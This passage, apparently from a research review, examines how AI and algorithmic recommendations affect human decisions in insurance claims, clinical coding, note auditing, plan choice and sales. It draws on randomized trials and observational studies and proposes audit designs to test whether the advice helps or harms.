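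Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, had 15 Norwegian and Swedish coders each code 20 notes, with a tool that suggested five to seven codes for diseases of the digestive system. Swedish authorities had found 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care to be wrong, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The tool cut the time for long notes by 123 seconds, or 46%, but made no significant difference for short ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but neither gain was statistically significant. For long notes, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 20. That range is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated the notes as independent although each coder had coded ten of them.

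Other studies did find better coding. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, coders took 30–40% less time with AI, reported fewer wrong codes and missed fewer correct ones, whatever their experience. Chomutare and colleagues cite an earlier Taiwanese tool that improved quality but saved no time. The effects on speed and accuracy seem to depend on the tool and the notes, so an insurer or hospital cannot infer one from the other.

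### Auditors who began to see AI recommendations

An auditor may check a note after a clinician writes it or a coder codes it. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied ten licensed therapists who worked as auditors at Headway, a US network of 80,000 mental health providers. The auditors read notes from patients' first appointments and passed or failed each note on 13 items, such as whether it recorded the patient's history of trauma or self-harm. Headway did not use the results to deny payment, but clinicians who failed could have to go through retraining.

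From August 2025, auditors also saw a pass or fail recommendation for each item, with a short explanation based on passages from the note. These came from Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic. The researchers compared 2,677 notes from the first two months with 9,711 from the four months before. Mean review time fell by 8%, from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes per note, and the average pass rate rose by about 2%.

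The average change was small, but individual changes in pass rates, apparently for one auditor on one item, ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. The large changes were all on items where auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time, and pass rates on other items hardly changed. Auditors passed far fewer notes on the item about whether the treatment plan was based on evidence, and more on the items about trauma history, self-harm and harm to others.

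The AI's influence is a plausible explanation. If an auditor agrees with the AI on 97% of notes, her pass rate must be within three percentage points of the AI's. So if her pass rate on treatment plans has fallen by 20 points and now nearly matches the AI's, she is in effect applying the AI's standard. But high agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, because an auditor and a model may independently agree on an easy item. No AI output was available for the earlier months, so there is no baseline for how often the auditors would have agreed with it anyway. Headway could obtain one by running the same model on the old notes.

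The notes may also have changed. Headway retrains clinicians who fail, which could raise pass rates over time, though it would not easily explain a sharp fall on one item. The time saving is also uncertain because, with ten auditors and no comparison group, a few fast readers could have lowered the average time if they took on more of the work in August.

An experiment outside insurance gives stronger evidence of influence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared 410 people labelling texts with or without a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions gave answers closer to the model's and felt more confident, but were no faster. The model also appeared much more accurate when scored against their labels than against those of people working alone. An insurer risks the same overestimate if it measures a model's accuracy by how often auditors who see its suggestions agree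 with it.

### What a re-audit would settle

A move towards the AI's answer does not show whether that answer was right. McLeod and colleagues suggest that trauma history may appear in several parts of a note, where auditors could easily miss it, in which case the higher pass rate would be a correction. But auditors might also have accepted an explanation that cited an irrelevant passage. Such corrections do happen in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling outside insurance, where an expert who took a second look found several examples that a language model had identified and people had missed. In coding, which Chomutare and colleagues studied, they would show up as fewer missed codes.

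To settle the question, Headway could give experts a random mix of notes from before and after August. The experts would judge each item without seeing the date, the AI's recommendation or the auditor's answer. Suppose auditors passed 80% of treatment plans before they had the AI and 60% afterwards. The same fall could have three quite different explanations:

| Experts pass, earlier notes | Experts pass, later notes | Likely explanation |
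|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Auditors were too lenient, and the advice corrected them |
| 80% | 80% | The advice made auditors too strict |
| 80% | 60% | The notes got worse, and auditors noticed |

The experts' and auditors' answers should also be compared for each note, because an auditor who wrongly passes ten notes and wrongly fails ten others makes 20 errors but still has the correct pass rate.

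### Which records a manager should sample

McLeod and colleagues recommend having experts settle the cases where auditor and AI disagree, and periodically reviewing items where agreement is high but the pass rate has shifted. As with VA's overrides, checking only the disagreements would miss the wrong advice that people accepted. Suppose an auditor and the AI both pass 570 of 1,000 notes on one item, both fail 400 and disagree on 30. A manager could send the experts all 30 disagreements and 60 random notes from each of the other two groups. If the experts found the auditor wrong on 12 of the disagreements, six of the sampled passes and three of the sampled fails, scaling up the samples would give about 89 errors in total, about 77 of them on notes where the auditor and the AI agreed.

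This still does not show whether the advice caused the errors. To find out, the manager needs notes that the same auditors judged without it. The simplest way to get them is to keep hiding the recommendation on a random one in ten notes, while recording what it would have been. If the experts find errors in 14% of the notes judged without advice and 9% of those judged with it, the advice is helping. If the rate without advice is only 5%, the advice is doing harm. The hidden cases must also include enough notes on which the AI was wrong, so a manager may need to collect them for several months before judging a rare item.

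Coding needs a slightly different sample, because a review of the submitted codes can find unsupported codes but not missing ones. To find missing codes, an experienced coder has to read some complete charts without the tool, including the pages where it highlighted nothing. The manager should choose these charts at random and count errors that raised the payment separately from those that lowered it. If a tool adds unsupported diagnoses as often as it misses real ones, the number of codes per chart will stay the same and the total bill may too, even as individual patients' records become less accurate.

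## Advising people which insurance to buy

The strongest randomized evidence on algorithmic advice in the insurance industry comes from research on buying and selling insurance, not on claims. An agency in China randomly decided which of 11,125 sales agents would see a prediction of who wanted to buy. In the United States, researchers randomly gave older patients different versions of a tool for choosing a drug plan. Buyers and sales agents have different goals than claims handlers, so the effects may not be the same size for claims. But the trials help explain how a recommendation differs from plain facts, and what happens to the parts of a job that the advice does not cover.

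### A tool for choosing a drug plan

Medicare members can buy prescription drug coverage from private insurers and change plans every autumn, but only about 10% switch each year. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale tested an online tool meant to help them choose a plan in *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024). The detailed figures come from the March 2022 revision of an earlier version, *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (2019).

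In late 2016, the researchers invited 29,451 patients of a large Californian medical group, aged 66 to 85, to take part for a $50 gift certificate. The 1,185 who signed up (4%) had 22 plans to choose from and were randomly assigned to three groups. The control group of 384 people got a reminder and links to public resources, including Medicare's own plan finder. Another 391 could use a tool that imported their drug list from their medical records. It showed what each plan would cost them in a year, including the premium, and Medicare's star rating of the plan's quality. The remaining 410 could use a version of the tool that also gave each plan an "expert" score out of 100 and marked the three highest-scoring plans as recommended.

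The score was based only on the cost and the star rating, and both versions of the tool listed the plans in the same order. People who saw the score therefore got an opinion about the plans but no additional facts.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of offering facts | Effect of offering facts and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plan | 28% | +1 point | +8 points |
| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | +6 points | +8 points |
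| Expected yearly saving from changing plan | $112 | about $50 more | $94 more |
| Chose one of the three top-scoring plans | 39% | +5 to 6 points | +5 to 6 points |

The version of the tool with the score clearly increased switching. The version with only the facts had no effects that can be reliably distinguished from zero, and the difference in switching between the two versions was significant only at the 10% level. About a fifth of the people offered the tool never logged in. Among those who used the version with the score, switching rose by ten percentage points and the expected saving by $116.

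The advice did not save people time. The score raised the share of people who spent more than an hour choosing a plan by eight percentage points, from 75% in the control group. People also used the tool more intensively when it included the score, so they don't seem to have simply accepted the recommendation.

The savings are estimates based on the drugs that people were already taking, essentially the same calculation that the tool showed them, so the advice and the measure of its success have the same source, as with the Chilean alert. A woman who chose a more expensive plan because she expected to need new drugs would count as having chosen worse.

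### Learning facts and learning what to value

Bundorf and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a score with no new facts could change anyone's choice. In simplified form, the value of a plan to a buyer is

value = *β*₁ × cost + *β*₂ × stars + *β*₃ × brand

The cost, stars and brand are features of the plan, and each *β* is the weight the buyer gives that feature. The weight on cost is negative. Buyers can be wrong about the features or unsure about the weights. The researchers call the effect of advice "learning" when it corrects a belief about a feature and "interpretation" when it changes a weight.

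Suppose a buyer is comparing a three-star plan that costs $900 a year with a four-star plan that costs $1,500. If she thought the four-star plan cost $2,000, she can learn the correct price from the tool. But she still has to decide whether an extra star is worth $600 a year. The researchers estimate that people who saw only the facts valued an extra star at about $740 a year, so if she valued it as they did, she would choose the four-star plan. People who also saw the score valued it at $257 less, or about $483, which would make the three-star plan the better choice for her.

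Comparing the three groups tests for both effects. Showing people the facts changed the estimated weights, which suggests that they did not already know all the features. Adding a score based on the same facts changed the weights further, which suggests that they also did not fully know how much each feature mattered to them. People with the score gave less weight to star ratings and well-known brands.

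The evidence for interpretation is less direct than it appears from the model. People may have picked a plan because it was labelled "recommended for you", without changing how much they valued a star. This would still show up in the model as a change in weights. The comparison with the control group has a different weakness. As the researchers acknowledge, people without the tool may have considered fewer plans.

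It is also hard to say whether a change in weights is an improvement. A buyer who favors a famous brand might overvalue it out of habit, or she might have good reasons to trust its customer service. The score applied the same formula to everyone and did not account for such preferences. The researchers considered learning the weights from similar customers' choices instead, but warned that this would also copy those customers' mistakes.

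An insurer could use the same three groups to test a claims tool. Some nurses would get no tool, some would see facts extracted from the file, and some would see the same facts with a recommended decision. If only the recommendation changes their decisions, the tool is changing how strictly they judge claims, and the insurer should check whether its managers and medical experts agree with that level of strictness.

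### Why those who would respond most stayed away

Among people offered the version with the score, those who used the tool switched 27 percentage points more often than those who didn't. But the randomized comparison shows that using it raised switching by only ten points. The other 17 points arose because the people who logged in were already more likely to switch. An insurer could overestimate a new tool's effect in the same way if it lets claims handlers decide whether to open the tool and then compares those who do with those who don't.

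The researchers also estimated whose choices the tool would have changed most. They used machine learning to find groups that responded differently, based on ten characteristics such as age, number of drugs and use of online medical records, and then predicted the effect for all 29,451 people they had invited. The predicted effects were larger for older people, women, non-white patients and especially those who rarely used their online records. On average, the tool would have increased switching by three to four percentage points more among people who did not sign up than among those who did. The version with only the facts would have saved them nearly 50% more.

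This has two plausible explanations. Someone who rarely uses a computer may need a whole afternoon to work through the tool, so skipping it can be sensible even if she would save money. She may also underestimate the benefit, because she cannot know that another plan covers her drugs better until she compares the plans. Someone who compares plans every year finds the tool easier to use and knows better what it offers, but is also less likely to be in a bad plan.

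These predictions are much less certain than the trial's main results. With so few participants, the researchers could not rule out that the tool affected everyone equally, and they had to extrapolate to people who had refused to take part. Still, the pattern is a reason not to rely on volunteers. If the claims handlers who most need help are also the least comfortable with software, an optional tool may mainly reach colleagues who need it less.

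### Giving the score to an insurance agent

A private exchange that sells Medicare plans to retirees of large employers instead gave a score from the same technology to the agents who advise customers by phone. In 2015, the agents had to leave their usual software to use it, and few did so consistently. By the 2017 enrolment season, the exchange had built it into their software, trained them and required them to request recommendations for every customer. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2021) compared about 31,000 plan choices from 2015 with about 28,000 from 2017. All four researchers own stakes in Picwell, which makes the tool.

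The agent enters the customer's age, sex, location and medications. The tool finds similar people in a database of past claims and calculates what they would have paid out of pocket under each available plan. It adds the premium and a penalty for financial risk, then converts the result to a score out of 100. Plans scoring 90 or more appear in green, those scoring 75 to 89 in yellow, and the rest in red.

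In 2015, customers chose plans with expected costs averaging $1,261 a year more than the cheapest plan. In 2017, the average was $895. Some of that drop could have come from changes in the available plans, so the researchers estimated how much weight agents and customers had given each feature in 2015 and simulated what they would have chosen from the 2017 plans. The simulated choices would have cost an average of $1,173 a year more than the cheapest plan. That is $278 more than the actual 2017 average, and the researchers took this difference as their estimate of the gain from the tool.

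Most of the change came from how people weighed premiums against out-of-pocket costs. In 2015, a dollar of premium influenced the choice about 6.5 times as much as a dollar of expected out-of-pocket spending, although both cost the customer a dollar. In 2017, they had about the same influence. Calls also became 21% shorter, falling from an average of 53 minutes to 42.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial of the tool. The exchange assigned customers to agents at random, which allows a fair comparison between agents, but every agent got the tool in the same period. National enrolment data showed no similar shift towards plans with lower out-of-pocket costs, so a general trend probably doesn't explain the change. Training and other changes at the exchange could still have contributed.

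The $278 also depends on Picwell's own cost predictions, which explain only about 7% of the variation in non-drug medical spending. A better check is whether customers stayed in their plans. Of those who chose the top-scoring plan in 2017, 3.2% switched the following year, compared with 8.4% of those in red plans. Customers who accept a recommendation may differ from those who refuse it, so the researchers also used the random assignment of customers to agents. They report that customers whose agents typically chose plans scoring three points higher were seven percentage points less likely to switch. The direction of this effect is believable, but its size is implausibly large because it would eliminate nearly all switching.

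### Did weaker agents overtake the best?

The researchers ranked agents by how much their customers overpaid in 2015, after accounting for differences between customers, and estimated how each fifth of the agents changed.

| Agents, by their 2015 results | Cost above the cheapest plan, 2015 | Estimated yearly gain by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | $893 | −$55 |
| Second | $1,086 | $118 |
| Middle | $1,213 | $133 |
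| Fourth | $1,369 | $305 |
| Weakest fifth | $1,734 | $354 |

In an earlier version of the study, Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020) concluded that weaker agents with AI gave better recommendations than the best agents had given without it. The table supports the slightly more modest claim that the weakest agents with the tool roughly matched the best without it. All five groups had similar results in 2017, but the best agents would have done $55 better by choosing as they had in 2015.

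Some of the weakest agents may also have had bad luck in 2015. They would then have improved without any tool, while the luckiest agents would have got worse. Gruber and colleagues argue that if luck were the cause, the best agents would have lost as much as the weakest gained, which did not happen. But the average gain across the five groups was about $170. The best agents fell $226 short of that average and the weakest exceeded it by $183, which is close to what we would expect if the tool helped everyone equally and luck caused the differences. Agents with more than 50 customers in each year, whose results depend less on chance, also converged in how they weighed premiums and other costs, which is a stronger argument against luck.

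### Did agents neglect doctor networks?

The tool did not account for which doctors a plan covers. A cheap plan may be a bad choice for a man who would have to leave the cardiologist he has seen for ten years. Agents could look up doctors in separate software in both years, but a green score and a shorter call might have made them less likely to check.

The researchers tested this by estimating how much a broad network increased a plan's chance of being chosen. This effect did not fall after the tool arrived, and if anything it rose slightly. It also stayed about the same among agents with poor results in 2015, who relied on the tool for the biggest improvements in cost.

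This is good evidence that agents still cared about broad networks. It is weaker evidence of whether they checked each customer's own doctors, because the measure describes a plan's network across a whole state. An agent could prefer plans with many doctors and still forget to ask about a customer's cardiologist. Testing whether agents checked would require the exchange to record which doctors each customer wanted to keep and whether the chosen plan covered them.

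The researchers also examined how often customers chose Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that runs its own hospitals and employs its own doctors. Among customers for whom Kaiser would cost over $1,000 a year more than the cheapest plan, 61% chose it in 2015 and 25% in 2017. Many others kept choosing it when the extra cost was smaller. The researchers conclude that agents weighed the customer's preference against the price instead of simply following the score. That is plausible, but some customers who gave up Kaiser may have valued it at more than $1,000.

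### A prediction of who wants to buy

The Chinese trial found more signs of neglect. Liu (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services*, studied a large independent agency whose sales agents share articles and advertisements on the social network WeChat. The agents can see who opens each item and how long they spend on it. From August to November 2021, the agency gave 5,430 randomly chosen agents an AI prediction of how likely each reader was to buy insurance, labelled high, middle or low intent. The other 5,695 agents saw only the reading records. The AI used the same records, so the trial tested the effect of processing information for agents, not of giving them new data.

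Agents with the AI's prediction sold 11% more policies, brought in 14% more in total premiums and earned 16% more in commission. They concentrated on the readers whom the AI rated highly. High-intent readers were more likely to buy than low-intent ones, by 1.6 percentage points when agents lacked the prediction and by 2.9 points when they had it. Agents with less education, less experience or weaker past sales learned the most from the prediction.

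But besides selling insurance, agents help customers complete a health declaration and collect other information that the insurer needs to judge the customer's risk. They can also turn away people who seem likely to cause trouble later. The AI didn't help with this work, and the agents who saw its predictions seem to have done less of it. Every 100 additional views of product pages went with 4.7 additional views of health declaration pages in the control group, but only 1.7 among agents who saw the predictions. These agents also spent less effort looking up diseases and checking whether an insurer was likely to accept the customer.

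These page counts cover only agents who sold at least one policy. Because the prediction increased sales, the two groups may no longer be perfectly comparable. Agents could also have asked about a customer's health by phone, which the app would not have recorded.

Liu then looked for adverse selection, in which people at higher risk buy more insurance. The test was whether customers with more coverage also claimed more, after accounting for things like age, sex and the price of the policy:

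log(claims) = *a* + *b* × log(coverage) + other factors

If *b* is positive, people who buy more coverage tend to have higher claims. Liu found no such link in the control group. Among high- and middle-intent customers whose agents had the prediction, 1% more coverage was associated with claims 0.15% to 0.5% higher.

Liu concludes that these agents brought in riskier customers, but the test does not quite show that. Suppose half of each agent's customers buy small policies and half buy large ones. With ordinary agents, both kinds of customer claim $500 on average. With agents who have the prediction, customers with small policies claim $400 on average and those with large policies claim $600. Coverage and claims are now linked, but the overall average is still $500, so the average customer is no riskier. Customers with more coverage may also take less care or be readier to claim, as Liu acknowledges.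 The finding is still a warning for the insurer, but comparing the average cost of claims between the two groups of agents would show more directly whether the new customers are riskier.

### How help with one task can worsen another

Advice can worsen the work it does not cover, such as health questions, because it makes selling more profitable. It could also improve that work, because agents who waste less time on uninterested readers have more time for it.

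Suppose an agent has one free hour. She could call another reader, who has a 5% chance of buying a policy that pays her $150 in commission, so the call is worth $7.50 to her on average. Or she could carefully check the health declaration of someone who has already decided to buy. That earns her nothing now, but it might prevent a dispute with the insurer, and she values that chance at $10, so she chooses the declaration. Then the AI identifies a reader with a 10% chance of buying. Calling him is worth $15, so she makes the call and hurries through the declaration, even though checking it carefully would be as useful as before.

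Several of Liu's results fit this explanation. Among middle-intent customers, the link between coverage and claims grew more for former clients, who are easier to sell to. The link grew less when the agent had sold for only a few insurers and so had more to lose by annoying one of them. Agents weren't paid directly for good risk information, but insurers could stop working with them and the agency could block their accounts.

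Liu also considers whether agents used the prediction as a substitute for asking their own questions, since someone eager to buy health insurance might be ill. The AI's ratings did not predict claims, so an agent who inferred illness from them would have been mistaken. The link between coverage and claims strengthened less for customers who had read many different articles, whose interest was a weaker sign of their health. This is consistent with agents substituting the prediction for their own questions, but the evidence is indirect.

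The American agents may have kept paying attention to networks because a customer on the phone can object immediately if a plan excludes his doctor. They also received the same bonus whichever Medicare Advantage plan he chose. In China, the insurer bore most of the cost of poor risk information, often much later. The two studies differ in too many other ways to test this explanation. If it is right, an employer that introduces a tool should watch tasks that take time, bring the worker no immediate reward and mainly benefit someone else.

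Claims handlers also have tasks on which the software gives no advice. If an alert helps an examiner find duplicate bills and her manager counts the money she recovers, she may spend less time checking whether the insurer has underpaid anyone, even if she puts just as much effort into finding duplicates. A trial that scored only duplicate bills would miss this, so the expert panel should judge the whole claim, including the parts the software doesn't cover.

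### Whose interest each measure serves

The three studies measure success in ways that favour different people, and an improvement for one can be a loss for another.

| Measure | Who benefits most when it improves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected plan cost | The buyer | Her doctors, future illness and other preferences |
| Shorter calls | The exchange | Questions that agents no longer ask |
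| More premiums and commission | The agency, insurer and agent | Whether the buyer needs the policy |
| Fewer cancellations | The buyer and the insurer | Bad policies that nobody has noticed yet |
| Weaker link between coverage and claims | The insurer and its other customers | Whether the buyer has enough coverage |

Switching plans can mean different things in different studies. Bundorf and colleagues used switching to measure whether the tool had changed people's choices. Gruber and colleagues treated switching a year later as a sign that the agent had recommended the wrong plan. Both interpretations are reasonable, so a manager who knows only that switching rose cannot tell whether customers are better off.

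There is little evidence on whether the prediction helped or hurt the Chinese buyers. Liu found no evidence that it increased cancellations caused by poor fit, and agents offered a wider range of products. But agents also became more likely to sell policies with high commission rates to high-intent customers. Cancellations are a weak measure of harm, because a buyer may not discover a gap in her coverage until she makes a claim. The insurer may also refuse to pay if her agent rushed the health declaration and left it incomplete.

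Advice that lowers each buyer's expected costs can still make generous plans more expensive. After the American exchange introduced its tool, healthier customers moved towards plans with low premiums, and the link between poor health and more generous plans became stronger. If mostly sick people remain in the generous plans, insurers have to charge more for those plans, and the people who most need the coverage pay the higher price. Gruber and colleagues did not estimate the cost of this shift, because Medicare reduces the risk by paying insurers more for sicker members and the exchange was too small a part of the market to affect prices much. If every Medicare buyer used such a tool, the average saving of $278 could overstate the benefit, because it assumes that premiums would stay the same.

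## Finding out why advice fails: effort, beliefs, incentives and skill

In the earlier worked example, handlers decided 70 of 100 claims correctly on their own but only 40 when they saw wrong advice. An insurer with this result still has to find out why. The handlers may have stopped reading the files, or they may read them carefully but combine the advice badly with what they have read. They may know the right answer but fear having to defend it to a manager. Or, after years with the software, they may have lost the skill to decide such claims well. The cause matters because urging handlers to read more carefully will achieve little if they already read everything.

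The clearest tests of these explanations come from studies of recruiters, radiologists, employment caseworkers and endoscopists, so the results apply to insurance claims only where the same conditions hold. The most basic condition is that the file contains something that could expose a wrong recommendation. Without that information, paying more attention, reasoning well or being willing to overrule the advice won't help.

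### Effort: when better advice makes checking less worthwhile

A careful check takes time, and the better the software is, the less often the check changes the decision. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a model of this problem for a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate is good enough. She can follow the AI's signal, or pay a cost *C* to learn the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and *C* lies between 0 and ½. If *P* is the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, she makes the effort only when

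*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

With *C* = 0.1, she checks when *P* is between 10% and 90% and otherwise goes along with the AI. More accurate AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1 more often, so she checks fewer candidates. For claims, if half of them are valid and *C* is 0.1, Dell'Acqua's formulas give these results:

| Accuracy of the advice alone | Claims decided without checking | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
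|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0% | 0 |
| 75% | 20% | 10 |
| 85% | 51% | 16 |
| 95% | 84% | 9 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

Replacing advice that is 75% accurate with advice that is 85% accurate increases errors by more than half, and errors fall again only as the advice gets close to perfect. This result depends partly on the simplifying assumption that checking always reveals the right answer. If people still make mistakes after checking, errors start higher and good advice can reduce them more, though Dell'Acqua expects the dip in accuracy to remain.

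The recruiter in the model skips a check only when it would take more effort than it is worth to her. But a wrong decision usually harms the employer, or the patient, far more than the person making it. A nurse who bore the full consequences of a wrongful refusal would have a tiny *C* and would check nearly everything.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematical ability. He made the résumés from the records of people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so he could check the recruiters' judgments. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to have either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with AI how accurate it was. The results exclude the first 12 résumés, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters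 who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score out of 10, counting confidence | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI scored slightly higher than those with the 85% AI when the scoring took their confidence into account (*p* of 0.05 to 0.06), and most of the advantage came from experienced recruiters. When the scoring counted only whether decisions were right or wrong, the gap was about one percentage point and could easily be chance.

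The idea of people falling asleep explains only part of this. The 85% AI did not significantly reduce the time recruiters spent compared with having no AI. The gap in time arose because recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% more time than those with no AI. The model does not predict this increase, since it assumes people check most when they have no advice. Recruiters may have worked harder because they had an opinion to argue with.

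Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have got about 85% right by accepting all its recommendations. They rejected a quarter of them and got only 74% right, so they must have rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones. They seem to have misjudged when their own opinion was better than the AI's, since inattention does not explain that pattern.

Low effort is a plausible cause in claims work if handlers know roughly how accurate the software is and checking its advice adds to their own work. The recruiters had both an accuracy figure and practice with feedback, whereas a nurse may hear about the software's mistakes only through the occasional appeal. Signs of low effort are that handlers open fewer documents, especially when the software seems sure, and miss things that anyone who read the file would have found, such as the physiotherapy notes on page 40. Dell'Acqua recorded which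 sections of each résumé the recruiters opened, and an insurer can do the same with claim files. It can then give handlers old claims with advice from a weaker or a stronger version of the software, chosen at random, and see whether they open fewer documents with the stronger one. A bonus for accuracy on some of these claims would also be useful, because it should help handlers who have stopped checking more than those who check but reason badly.

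### Beliefs: when people combine the advice badly with what they know

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They independently varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability that each disease was present and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. They compared the radiologists' assessments with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

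The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards its predictions when they saw them. Yet seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did, bringing their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' answers. The predictions improved accuracy when the predicted probability of a disease was near zero and reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the range. Low effort is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

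The researchers compared many of the radiologists' estimates for the same patient with and without the AI to work out how they combined the two. The rule is easiest to write in odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the advice)

The strength of the advice is how many times more common such a prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who reasoned correctly would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI added to her own reading. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of that weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

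A nurse who reasoned like this could go wrong in two ways. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a request should be refused. The software then finds something she cannot see, such as a record of the same operation last year, and findings like that are 16 times as common among requests that should be refused as among those that should be approved. This should raise her odds in favor of refusal from 1:4 to 4:1, or an 80% chance. If she weighted the evidence as the radiologists did, she would only reach 38% and would approve the request.

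Now suppose that she and the software both use the same thin physiotherapy notes. Of all requests, 20% should be refused, but among those with thin notes, the figure is 48%. The software gives this request a 40% chance of deserving refusal. If 44% of requests with both thin notes and a 40% score should be refused, the score should lower her estimate slightly, from 48% to 44%. She could mistake the score for a second reason to refuse because it is twice the average, but it mostly reflects the notes she has already read, and many requests with notes this thin score higher.

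| What the software used | Nurse's estimate alone | Correct estimate with advice | Her estimate with the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record she cannot see | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| The notes she has already read | 48% | 44% | 55% |

If she refuses whenever her estimate is above 50%, the advice based on the shared notes turns a correct approval into a wrongful refusal, because she counts the same notes twice. If her only mistake were giving the software too little weight, she would always move in the right direction and never too far, so she would waste good advice but decide no worse than without it. Telling her to trust the software more would therefore help with the hidden record but make her error with the shared notes worse. At full weight, she would put the chance that the request deserves refusal at 71%.

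The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, though correct reasoning would have lowered them. The weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied widely, and about 48% of them did better with the AI.

### Why other radiologists followed wrong suggestions

Other radiologists have made obvious mistakes by following AI advice, which is odd if radiologists give AI too little weight. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

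| Readers' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they include mistakes that readers would have made without advice. A smaller study in the same review had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI, in a test set with an unusually large number of errors. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. The absence of an alert is also advice, and the readers seem to have taken it as a sign that there was nothing to find.

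The two patterns are compatible because someone can give advice too little weight in general and still follow it when her own opinion is weak. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far people move towards AI advice across all cases, while the mammogram figures cover only cases where any move towards it is a mistake. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 45% chance that a request should be refused, and the software wrongly reports a finding of strength 16. Even if she gives the AI as little weight as the radiologists did, her estimate rises to 63% and she refuses the request.

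The form of the advice may also matter. The chest radiologists saw a probability and gave one in response, so they could move part of the way towards the advice. The mammogram readers saw a single rating on a standard scale and had to choose one themselves, just after watching the supposed AI get ten in a row right. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which of these factors mattered. People also follow wrong advice from humans. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors lost about as much accuracy when they believed that the wrong advice came from a human expert as when they believed that the same advice came from a machine.

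Claims handlers may be more prone to double counting than radiologists, since the nurse handling a claim and the software often read the same submission and neither has much other information. Handlers who double count become more certain when the advice repeats what is in the file, and hardly react when it draws on records they cannot see. To measure this, an insurer can take old claims that an expert panel has ruled on and ask handlers for the probability that each should be refused, before and after they see the advice. It then groups the claims by first estimate and software score. If the panel refused 44% of the claims in a group, the handlers' final estimates for that group should average 44%. The test requires a few thousand claims and assumes that asking for a number does not change how handlers think.

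General training in AI may not be enough to correct such mistakes. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Incentives: when the advice changes what a manager can see

A handler can work hard and assess a case correctly, yet act against her own assessment because the advice has changed how her employer will judge her. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, found signs of this in the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm there predicted how many days each newly unemployed person would take to find a job. The service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early.

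The study covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. Each caseworker first gave her own estimate and then saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of her cases. Caseworkers changed their beliefs only modestly, mainly about people with short predictions. That result comes from the 37% of cases in which they gave a second estimate, about three months later. By then they had also learned a good deal from the job seekers.

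Caseworkers' behaviour changed more clearly, and in the wrong direction. When the algorithm predicted a spell of 90 days or less, seeing the prediction made a second meeting within a month about six percentage points more likely. If the caseworker had also expected a short spell, the increase was about 13 points. When the algorithm and the caseworker both predicted 91 to 180 days, a second meeting became seven points less likely. People with predictions above 180 days, whom the service most wanted to help, got no more meetings than before.

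The extra attention seems to have worked. Among people with short predictions, the share who found a job within three months rose by almost seven percentage points, with no sign of lower pay or more frequent returns to unemployment. The predictions cannot have helped by being accurate, because they explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates.

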